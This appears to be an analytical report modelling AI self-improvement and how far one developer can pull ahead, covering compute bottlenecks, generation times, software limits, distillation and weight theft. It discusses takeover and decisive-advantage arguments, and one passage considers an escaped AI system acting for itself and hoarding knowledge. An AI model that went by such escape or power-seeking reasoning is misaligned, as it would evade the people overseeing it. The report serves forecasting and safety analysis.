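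Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold another way, by following a small difference in capability through successive rounds of AI development. The difference grows if a "reproduction number" is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. This number is the help that better AI gives to research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a difference in that paper corresponds to a ratio in this report. Under the law of motion, the reproduction number equals r.

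In Burtsev's basic model, more chips, money or researchers speed up progress without moving the threshold. A delay between making an improvement and using it in research doesn't move the threshold either, but it limits how fast a gap can widen. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, a small percentage lead would take at least ten months to double, however much effort the developers put in.

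The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that if the US economy is eight times the size of the UK's and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will stay eight times the size. The essay then considers a case where each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, with no trade and no copying. The US would at first grow eight times as fast as the UK, and by the time the equation sent US output to infinity, the UK would have grown by only a seventh. This feedback is much stronger than an r of 1.5 gives for software, so the gap widens far more in the essay's charts than in the table above.

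Luck is a more serious problem for the idea that the lag stays constant. In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random, and more often as the software gets better. This randomness leaves the threshold at r = 1 but replaces the single runaway date with a range of possible dates.

Applying their model separately to the two developers, with r = 1.5 and a three-month lead, gives the follower about a one in sixty chance of reaching the runaway first if each improvement raises the software level by 1%. If each raises it by 10%, the chance is about one in four, because a few lucky discoveries can make up three months. A short lead is therefore fairly safe only if progress consists of many small steps. Nobody knows whether it would, and some single changes, like the transformer, are large steps.

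### When one developer has more chips

If the developers have different stocks of chips, the follower no longer repeats the leader's path at the same speed. The easiest way to see what happens is to find the capability ratio at which both grow at the same proportional rate. Setting the two growth rates equal and solving gives

$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} = \left(\frac{c_L}{c_F}\right)^{r/(1-r)}$$

This balance ratio depends on r and the chips, but not on λ separately, which helps because the data are much more informative about r than about λ.

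If r is below 1, the ratio of the two developers' software levels moves towards this balance whatever the starting lead. A leader above the balance grows more slowly than the follower because its remaining problems are harder, and a leader below it grows faster. At r = 0.7, a developer with twice its rival's chips eventually reaches about five times its rival's software level.

Suppose the leader has twice the follower's software level but only half its chips. With the growth rates used above, the follower catches up in about five months and eventually becomes five times as capable as the former leader.

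This convergence can be slow. If two developers start level and one has twice the chips, that developer is 2.8 times as capable as the other after two years and 4.2 times as capable after ten. The final ratio also depends heavily on r, rising from 2 at r = 0.5 to 512 at r = 0.9. An r below 1 therefore rules out a self-reinforcing lead, but it doesn't guarantee that the developers end up with similar capabilities.

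With λ = 1, a developer with twice the chips moves along the same path at twice the speed, so the calendar lag between the two grows indefinitely even though the ratio settles near 5. After two years, the slower developer reaches the level the faster one reached a year earlier. After ten years, the lag is five years.

If r is exactly 1, the ratio between the two developers stays constant only if they have equal chips. Each developer grows at a constant rate set by its chips, so in this example, having twice the chips doubles the ratio every six months. A follower with even slightly more chips eventually overtakes the leader and keeps pulling away.

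If r is above 1, the balance ratio becomes a tipping point. A leader that is further ahead than the balance grows faster than the follower, which puts it further ahead still. A leader that is less far ahead grows more slowly and eventually loses its place. The time left until either developer's runaway is

$$T = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g}$$

where g is its current growth rate. Whoever is growing faster now therefore gets there first, even if its software is currently worse. The follower overtakes if

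$$\frac{c_F}{c_L} > \left(\frac{A_L}{A_F}\right)^{1-1/r}$$

With half the leader's software level and r = 1.5, the follower needs only 26% more chips to match the leader's growth rate. Because an r of 1.5 is only moderately above the threshold, doubling the software level raises the growth rate by just 26% (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), whereas doubling the chips doubles it (if λ is 1).

A follower that barely meets the condition may not overtake the leader in practice. With 50% more chips, the follower in this example passes the leader after 13.5 months, when both have about nine times the leader's original software level. With 30% more, it passes after 22.5 months, when both are at about 420 times that level. If software could improve only a hundredfold, the leader would reach that limit before the follower with 30% more chips caught up.

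Waiting also increases the number of chips a follower needs to win. If the follower that is three months behind with equal chips at r = 1.5 can buy more at month 3, it needs 13% more chips than the leader. That rises to 21% more at month 12, 38% more at month 18, and about 2.5 times as many as the leader at month 24. The lag stays at three months throughout, so a rival that judged its position by the lag alone would see no reason to hurry.

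Followers can also pool their chips. If two followers have equal software and each has as many chips as the leader, merging gives them twice the leader's chips. At r = 1.5, they would overtake a leader with up to eight times their software level. Forethought makes a similar point about countries. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world traded as a single bloc, it would outgrow the US. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, before it can outgrow everyone else by this route. Pooling would be harder for AI developers than trading is for countries, since the developers would have to share their best models and agree on who runs the merged project.

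### Kokotajlo's argument about short leads

The derivation can also test an argument that has influenced much of the debate about AI leads. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that a lead of ordinary length might be enough to give one project a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI progress were gradual and spread across many projects. Many people had concluded that no single project would gain such an advantage, because they thought the sudden jump Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described was unrealistic.

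Kokotajlo thought that a 30-year lead was too short for world domination during much of history but plausibly long enough since the Industrial Revolution. He inferred that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up. In the essay's scenario, where something like the Industrial Revolution happens again but much faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so one of them might start with such a lead and keep it for the few years that matter.

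One objection is that nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution, even though Britain was well ahead. Kokotajlo answered that spies and imitators had decades to copy from a whole economy, whereas an AI company could keep its discoveries inside one building for a few years. Another objection is that a company that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up revenue, so rivals that sell theirs can outspend it. Paul Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might use better technology to take over a government through lobbying rather than war.

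None of these objections identified what Kokotajlo later considered the main error. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong". Kokotajlo still believed that short leads are common and become more valuable as progress speeds up. The mistake was claiming that a leader could easily keep one. The original essay used a simple model in which projects discover ideas faster the more ideas they have. In that model the leader's lead grows when measured in ideas, and Kokotajlo had treated this as if the lead also grew when measured in time.

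The review compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public discoveries that everyone can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically when general progress speeds up, so keeping a three-year lead throughout an AI takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

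The two cars correspond to the case where both developers have equal chips, and the derivation also gives a constant lag there. It shows that this result doesn't depend on the review's particular model. If each idea raises the software level by the same percentage, the review's model is Ord's equation, with accelerating growth and no runaway. Suppose each idea is worth 1%, the leader has 110 ideas and the follower has 100. The leader's software is then about 10% better. When the leader has 1,100 ideas and the follower has 1,000, the lag is the same as before, but the leader's software is 2.7 times as good.

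A public discovery that improves both developers' software by the same percentage leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the leader's software is 1.41 times as good and software doubles every six months, the lag is three months. If public discoveries make software double ten times as fast, the lag is only nine days. Kokotajlo was right that the lag shrinks, but the leader's software is still 1.41 times as good.

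So the original argument fails when the acceleration comes from outside the leader. The lead needed for domination shrinks as progress speeds up, but the leader's actual lead shrinks just as fast, so it gets no closer to domination. The argument works when each developer's acceleration comes from its own secret research and r is above 1. The lead then stays at three months, while the amount of progress made in three months keeps growing. If r is below 1, even complete secrecy doesn't help, because progress slows and the same three months represents less progress each year.

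One commenter on the review asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and thought a better model might work that way. The derivation partly supports the commenter's suggestion. The calendar lag measures when a follower will reach the leader's current level, but the outcome of a fight or competition today depends on how good each side's software is today. The ratio compares their software at that moment, although it isn't enough to predict who would win.

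Kokotajlo returned to the subject in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), arguing mainly against its author, Tom Davidson. He argued that if progress runs 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead is like a 50-year lead in military technology, which would let a country as small as Israel defeat the United States. This follows from the derivation if the speed-up happens inside the leading country and the rival can't share in it.

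Kokotajlo imagined Israel with 5% of the world's computing power and the US with more than ten times as much, but conceded that the US would probably catch up quickly. Under the overtaking condition, a rival with ten times the chips can overtake a leader whose software is up to 1,000 times as good if r = 1.5. The limit is a million times at r = 1.2 and only 100 times at r = 2. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead could amount to a millionfold gap in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. If so, ten times the chips would be far too few to overtake the leader at r = 1.5 and would be right at the limit at r = 1.2. Kokotajlo's concession therefore holds early in the explosion, but might be wrong six months into a very fast one.

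Davidson also expected the follower to get roughly equal AI once the explosion ran out. If so, what the leader can do with its advantage before then matters more than how high the ratio peaks. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as an example.

In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that being ahead doesn't let a country dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons. The US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the US can't dominate either because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with a large enough technological lead would probably find a way to disable those weapons. That might be true of a millionfold lead in software, but it is much less plausible for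 the ratios of 1.2 to 2.6 that make up most of the table, even though the follower is just as many months behind in those cases.

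## Checking what could end the acceleration

While r is above 1, the leader's software is a growing multiple of the follower's. But r describes how software responds to research effort under present conditions, which an intelligence explosion would change within months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee acceleration later, because any link in the feedback loop can weaken.

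Their rough calibration also suggests that the loop can't yet sustain itself. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. So self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun.

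Once the acceleration begins, the leader could run short of chips for experiments, reach a minimum time for each round of improvement, or approach a limit on how good software can get. Each would slow the leader, but they would have quite different effects on the gap between it and its rivals.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use computing power. If an automated workforce grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

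Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli's σ was also an elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ%. When σ is 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power for experiments. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

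Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into the law of motion by making research effort a combination of research computing power, K, and labour, L:

$$E = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on computing power. After full automation, L grows in proportion to the software level A while K stays fixed. The table gives their conditions for an explosion, rewritten in terms of r and β.

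| σ | Research effort as AI labour grows | Condition for a lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to A | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Grows more slowly than A | (1 − γ)r above 1 |
| Below 1 | Levels off at a multiple of K | β below 0 |

The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

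To estimate σ, they collected headcounts, wages, training computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies bought so much more of it that salaries became a smaller share of their research costs. This implies a σ of about 2.6, which means that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

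In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

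| Data | σ, raw computing power | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. That is a generous description of the 0.89 estimate, which is on the other side of 1, although its difference from 1 is not statistically significant.

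The near-frontier estimates have a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their computing power, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Using a fixed ratio also puts the same data on both sides of the regression, so the nearly perfect fit (98% of the variation) is weaker evidence than it looks.

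### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson had answered the computing-power objection a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The estimates of σ then came from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI had cited a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a value this low would end an explosion before software had improved tenfold.

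Davidson converts each σ into a limit on how fast software could improve if a developer had unlimited AI labour but only today's chips. The calculation gives labour and computing power equal weight.

| σ | Maximum speed relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe. Unlimited AI labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the bad ones early and optimise every piece of code. Most of these improvements have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He therefore puts σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1.

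He also questions whether the manufacturing figures apply to an explosion. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but an explosion would also make the workers smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its top employee would progress six times as fast as if they were all as good as its median employee.

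Davidson also considers whether only near-frontier experiments matter. He argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Progress in algorithms hasn't slowed, so those experiments can't have been the bottleneck.

This is a good argument against a σ near zero, because then no number of extra researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker against a σ of 0.8, because the research workforce grew enormously over the same decade and could have compensated. The argument also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that each company's supply of such experiments stayed constant. Companies could settle the matter by publishing how they divide their chips.

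Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If small experiments are informative enough, doubling A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, so research effort doubles whatever σ is and the bottleneck disappears. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, better software doesn't ease the bottleneck, because it also allows larger training runs, and the experiments must grow enough to cancel the savings. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, but they might learn little from them about what works at much larger scales.

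Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI developers could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He says a σ of 0.83 makes little difference until AI labour is several orders of magnitude greater than the human contribution.

His own formula is less reassuring. With a thousand times today's research labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. The acceleration would also stop long before progress reached its maximum speed. Suppose r is 1.5 at today's mix of labour and computing power. As labour becomes abundant, each further increase adds less to research effort, so r falls. At a σ of 0.83, r reaches 1 and the acceleration stops once labour has grown 32-fold. Full automation might multiply labour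 several hundredfold at once, and progress would then jump to around ten times its old speed before slowing down. At a σ of 0.91, labour could grow about a thousandfold before the slowdown began.

### What a shortage of computing power does to the gap

When computing power is the binding constraint, research effort is proportional to the chips a developer uses for research, so each developer's proportional growth rate is proportional to

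$$K^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Better software no longer adds research effort and only means that the developer has already made the easier discoveries. The leader can still do more with its AI in every other activity, but its past progress now puts it at a disadvantage in research.

If the two developers have equal research chips, the capability ratio shrinks towards 1, even for values of λ and β that would otherwise give an explosion. In an example with λ = 1 and r = 1.5, the leader's software starts four times as good as the follower's, and the follower's software is initially growing at a rate that would double it in six months. The ratio falls to 1.9 after two years and 1.4 after five. The calendar lag doesn't change, because the follower still repeats the leader's path.

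If their chips differ, the ratio moves towards

$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} = \left(\frac{K_L}{K_F}\right)^{r}$$

whatever it was at the start. A developer with twice the research chips therefore ends up about 2.8 times as capable as its rival. Compare this with the tipping point in the previous section, where computing power for experiments was no obstacle. There, at r = 1.5, a leader with software ten times as good could stay ahead of a rival with twice its chips. Under a binding shortage the rival always wins eventually, although in this example it needs almost eight years to draw level.

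So if experiments are the bottleneck, an early software lead matters less than an early lead in chips.

### The minimum time for a round of improvement

In the law of motion, software improves continuously, but developers improve it in rounds. They find a better method, train a model with it, and use that model to look for the next method. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, as in the runaways of the previous section.

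In a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as in the earlier examples of an explosion.

A runaway requires the rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough. If they took 24 months, then 12, then 8, then 6 (24 divided by the number of the round), they would become arbitrarily short, but their total length would still grow without limit. If no round could take less than a day, only finitely many would fit before any given date. Each round would improve the software by a finite amount, so its level would still be finite by then, however large the improvements were. Ord therefore considers faster-than-exponential growth without a runaway the normal result.

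A minimum generation time can also return growth to an ordinary exponential. If each round doubles the software level, progress accelerates only because the rounds get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, the software level doubles at regular intervals. Growth could stay faster than exponential only if each round multiplied the software level by more than the last, which becomes harder as ideas run out. Ord thinks a plausible course is a slow exponential at human speed, a period of acceleration as AI shortens the rounds, a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

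A minimum generation time holds the capability ratio between two developers at a high level. Suppose each round doubles the software and the follower is three months behind. When rounds take six months, the leader is half a doubling ahead, a ratio of about 1.4. Once both developers have reached a minimum of one month, the leader is three doublings ahead, and the ratio stays at 8. Extra chips don't help the follower unless they make each round more productive, because the rounds are assumed to be as short as possible. The developer that reached the minimum first therefore tends to stay ahead, whereas under a shortage of computing power a follower with more chips can overtake.

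The most likely source of such a minimum is the three-month training run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like this would hold back an explosion. Developers could improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, or use efficiency gains to reach a given capability with less training. Some improvements need no training. For example, an AI system can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

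If Ord is right that an asymptote depends on how short rounds can eventually become, measuring r over a finite period cannot show that a runaway is coming. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the software level would be finite at every date, even though the first months would look like the start of a runaway. Ord therefore suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

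### Frictions inside the laboratory

Nathan Lambert expects much more ordinary obstacles. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but predicts that progress will in retrospect look closer to linear than exponential.

One obstacle is that AI agents are best at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set. The best human researchers get many ideas to work together in one model without damaging its other abilities, and Lambert thinks this is a very different skill. AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused great excitement in the late 2010s but never changed Lambert's job as a researcher. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers any time soon.

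Another limit is that parallel agents get in each other's way. Copies of the same model tend to propose similar ideas, and someone has to direct them. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 90% of a job can run in parallel and the other 10% has to run in sequence, even unlimited workers can't make it more than ten times as fast. Finally, people have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Lambert expects them to remain a bottleneck however good the models become.

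The estimates of r already include some of this, because λ accounts for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Most of the rest assumes that people stay in charge, so it matters more for how soon full automation arrives than for what happens afterwards. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads rose from 1% in March 2026, when the essay appeared, to 26% by August. This suggests that the supervision problem is shrinking, though it doesn't show that the loop accelerates.

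If Lambert is right that progress is linear, the effect on the gap between developers depends on what grows linearly. If the software level, A, rises by a constant amount each year, the ratio between the leader and a developer three months behind gets smaller over time. If instead AI gains a constant number of points each year on a scale like the Elo rating, where each point multiplies the odds of winning, then A grows exponentially and the ratio stays the same. Ord shows that chess progress fits either description, so "linear progress" could mean either that the leader's advantage is fading or that it is holding steady.

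### Limits on software

Any program needs some minimum amount of computation to do a top scientist's thinking, so software must stop improving somewhere. In the simulations behind Forethought's central r of 1.2, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far away that point is and how much progress an explosion could make before reaching it.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The copies do 900 times as much work as the human staff, but the number of chips stays fixed, so they expect software to improve only 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. They based this partly on the answers of five AI researchers, which implied a tenfold speed-up, and on a simple economic model, which implied a 15-fold one. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will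 already have made some of the easier discoveries.

They estimate the limit by starting from the human brain. They assume that the first AI able to automate research will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible, citing reasons such as that a person sees little data in a lifetime and only a small share of it is relevant to research. Together, they think, these gaps mean that training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient (6 to 16 orders of magnitude).

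The simulation draws each input at random from its range and tracks software progress one doubling at a time. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, set so that r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the acceleration ends after about two orders of magnitude of improvement, and progress slows from then on.

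| Progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into a year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These years of progress include recent gains from adding chips. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of the total to software, so getting three years of progress in one year from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

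Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, under the heading "Garbage in, garbage out", that their inputs are guesses. Their list of possible improvements on human learning originally came to as much as 14 orders of magnitude. They cut this to 10 because the total seemed extremely high and some items might overlap. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is just under three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at all follows directly from their decision to draw r evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4 and 3.6, since about 58% of that range is above 1. They also set σ to exactly 1 in the simulation, which rules out a hard bottleneck in computing power from the start.

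Training time is another difficulty. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, measured by how much research labour it provides, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. A three-month training run would then span eight doublings. They tested a version in which developers spend some of their gains on shorter training runs, and the results barely changed. But that version lets training runs keep getting shorter as progress speeds up, so it doesn't test Ord's objection that training times must eventually hit a minimum.

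The initial speed-up might affect the gap more than r does. Suppose software doubles every 11 days once research is fully automated, r is exactly 1, and the follower automates three months after the leader. By then the leader's software has doubled eight times, so it is about 250 times as good as the follower's, even though progress has not accelerated since the initial jump.

### A worked example with a limit

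The effect of a limit is easiest to see if we add one to the earlier example of two developers with equal chips. As before, λ = 1, r = 1.5, software initially grows at a rate that would double it in six months, and the follower is three months behind. This time, software follows the law of motion until it reaches 1,000 times the leader's starting level, then stops improving.

| Month | Leader's A | Follower's A | Capability ratio |
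|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 18 | 35 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 21 | 143 | 35 | 4.1 |
| 23.4 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 24.4 | 1,000 | 180 | 5.5 |
| 25.4 | 1,000 | 376 | 2.7 |
| 26.4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The lead takes almost two years to build. The ratio peaks at 10 when the leader reaches the limit, then falls back to 1 over the next three months, because the follower is growing at its fastest while the leader has stopped improving. In this example, the leader's software is at least twice as good as the follower's for about 11 months, and at least five times as good for less than three months.

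The ratio's peak depends on how much software can improve. The ratio would peak at 3.6 if the limit were a hundredfold improvement, and at about 2,000 if it were a millionfold improvement.

It depends even more on whether the limit is abrupt. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, r would fall steadily from 1.5 to zero as software approached 1,000 times its starting level. Progress would stop accelerating after a tenfold improvement, and the ratio would peak at about 1.7 around month 17. With a limit of a million times the starting level, the ratio would peak at about 2.3, compared with 2,000 if the limit were abrupt. Nobody knows whether returns would fall gradually or abruptly. Davidson and Houlden say that returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or might collapse much earlier.

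The ratio returns to 1 only if both developers face the same limit, and Ord lists several kinds. A physical limit applies to everyone. A limit of one type of AI, such as neural networks, would hold back the follower but not a leader that had found something better. Data could also be a limit. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in fields like biology might have to wait for real-world experiments. A developer with fewer chips would also miss any gains that appear only at large scale, so it would stay behind.

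If the leader and the follower face the same limit, the gap between them is temporary, and its importance depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up. Chan and colleagues note that scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation could slow even superhuman AI, and that better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. In a few months, the leader can't build much that the follower won't also be able to build. But cyberattacks don't require new factories, so the leader might have time to disable the follower's data centres. If the follower's chips survive those months, its software will become as good as the leader's.

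## Allowing for knowledge that reaches the follower

The analysis so far has assumed that the follower makes every discovery for itself. In practice, followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs. What they learn can shrink a gap that would otherwise grow, so an r above 1 no longer guarantees that the leader pulls away. The leader also has to improve its software fast enough to outweigh what the follower learns from it.

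### How knowledge gets out

The table lists the main channels. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What a secretive leader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods | Stop publishing |
| Staff moves | Methods, and a sense of what doesn't work | Tell fewer people and pay them to stay |
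| Distillation | Part of a finished model's ability | Block suspicious users or stop selling access |
| The leader's models as research tools | Research labour | Keep the best models internal |
| Stolen weights | A complete working model | Improve security |

Publication is the easiest channel to close, and the leading companies have largely closed it. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, concluded that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Full automation would narrow that channel too, since AI systems doing research can't leave for a competitor and the human staff would know less about how the latest model works. A follower could still find the same idea independently despite secrecy,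 but the law of motion already covers this as part of the follower's own research.

A follower can distill a leader's model without help from an insider. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They targeted its strongest skills, such as coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

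The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), saying that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and makes their work much faster and cheaper. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

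A leader that sells access can make distillation harder but probably can't prevent it. It can hide the steps a model takes to reach an answer, because those steps make good training material. But Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to look at a finished answer and write out the reasoning that might have produced it. Blocking accounts has limits too, since one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' work. Distillation also takes a lot of chips, so a follower short of them can't make full use of it.

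Unlike the other channels, theft of the leader's weights closes the whole gap at once. The thief gets a model as good as the leader's on the day of the theft, although it may not know how the leader trained the model. A leader that publishes and sells nothing is still exposed to theft, and its weights are worth more to a thief because there is no other way to get the model.

### Putting the leader's model to work

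A follower could also use the leader's model to do research. Suppose a leader builds a seventh model, uses it to build an eighth, and then sells access to the eighth. A rival could use the eighth to build a ninth, and would then be ahead without having paid to develop the seventh or the eighth. If this works, self-improvement makes a lead harder to keep, because rivals can use each model the leader sells to build a better one.

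The law of motion supports part of this argument. If both developers have the same computing power and both can use the leader's newest model, their AI researchers are equally good. The follower also has easier discoveries left to make, so its software improves faster than the leader's even if r is above 1. With λ = 1, r = 1.5 and software doubling every six months, a small gap would halve in about nine months. But the follower would need more chips or some luck to overtake the leader, because once it catches up, its problems are just as hard.

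The leader could respond by keeping its best models for its own researchers and selling weaker general models, narrow specialist ones, or products that its AI has made. A model won't help the follower's research if it is no better than what the follower already has, so a leader three months ahead would only have to hold back each new model for three months. The leader could also limit how much AI work an outsider can buy, since replacing a research staff takes a great deal of computing power. Terms of service that ban rivals from using a model for AI research are weaker protection, given how easily the distillers disguised themselves. Withholding models costs the leader revenue, so a company might not do it for long.

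An AI system acting for itself would have no reason to sell access. It wouldn't publish its methods or release its models, so rivals couldn't distil them or use them for research. The people who built it would still know how it worked before it escaped, its developer might have an old copy of the weights, and someone might find and copy the current ones. If the system had to earn money, its customers could train on whatever work it sold them. But it could read everything its rivals published and use any model they released, so most of the knowledge would go to the leader.

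### Hanson's case for leakage

In *Friendly Teams*, part of a debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Hanson (2008) doubted that any project could pull far ahead of the rest. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could become tools for making better tools. Engelbart's team pioneered the graphical interface and introduced the mouse to the public in 1968. Yet it never became radically more productive than anyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

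In a later post in the debate, Hanson listed 15 things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaks and shared technical standards reduce the lead, while past wins that help a competitor win again increase it. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking far more easily in the later cases.

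Yudkowsky expected AI improvements to stay where they were made. He thought two AI systems that learned about apples separately would store the knowledge in incompatible forms, and nobody in 2008 could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new system. Changes to a system's code would be just as hard to transfer. Hanson replied that most technologies start with many incompatible designs and then converge on one, and that anyone who keeps an unusual design after that tends to fall behind.

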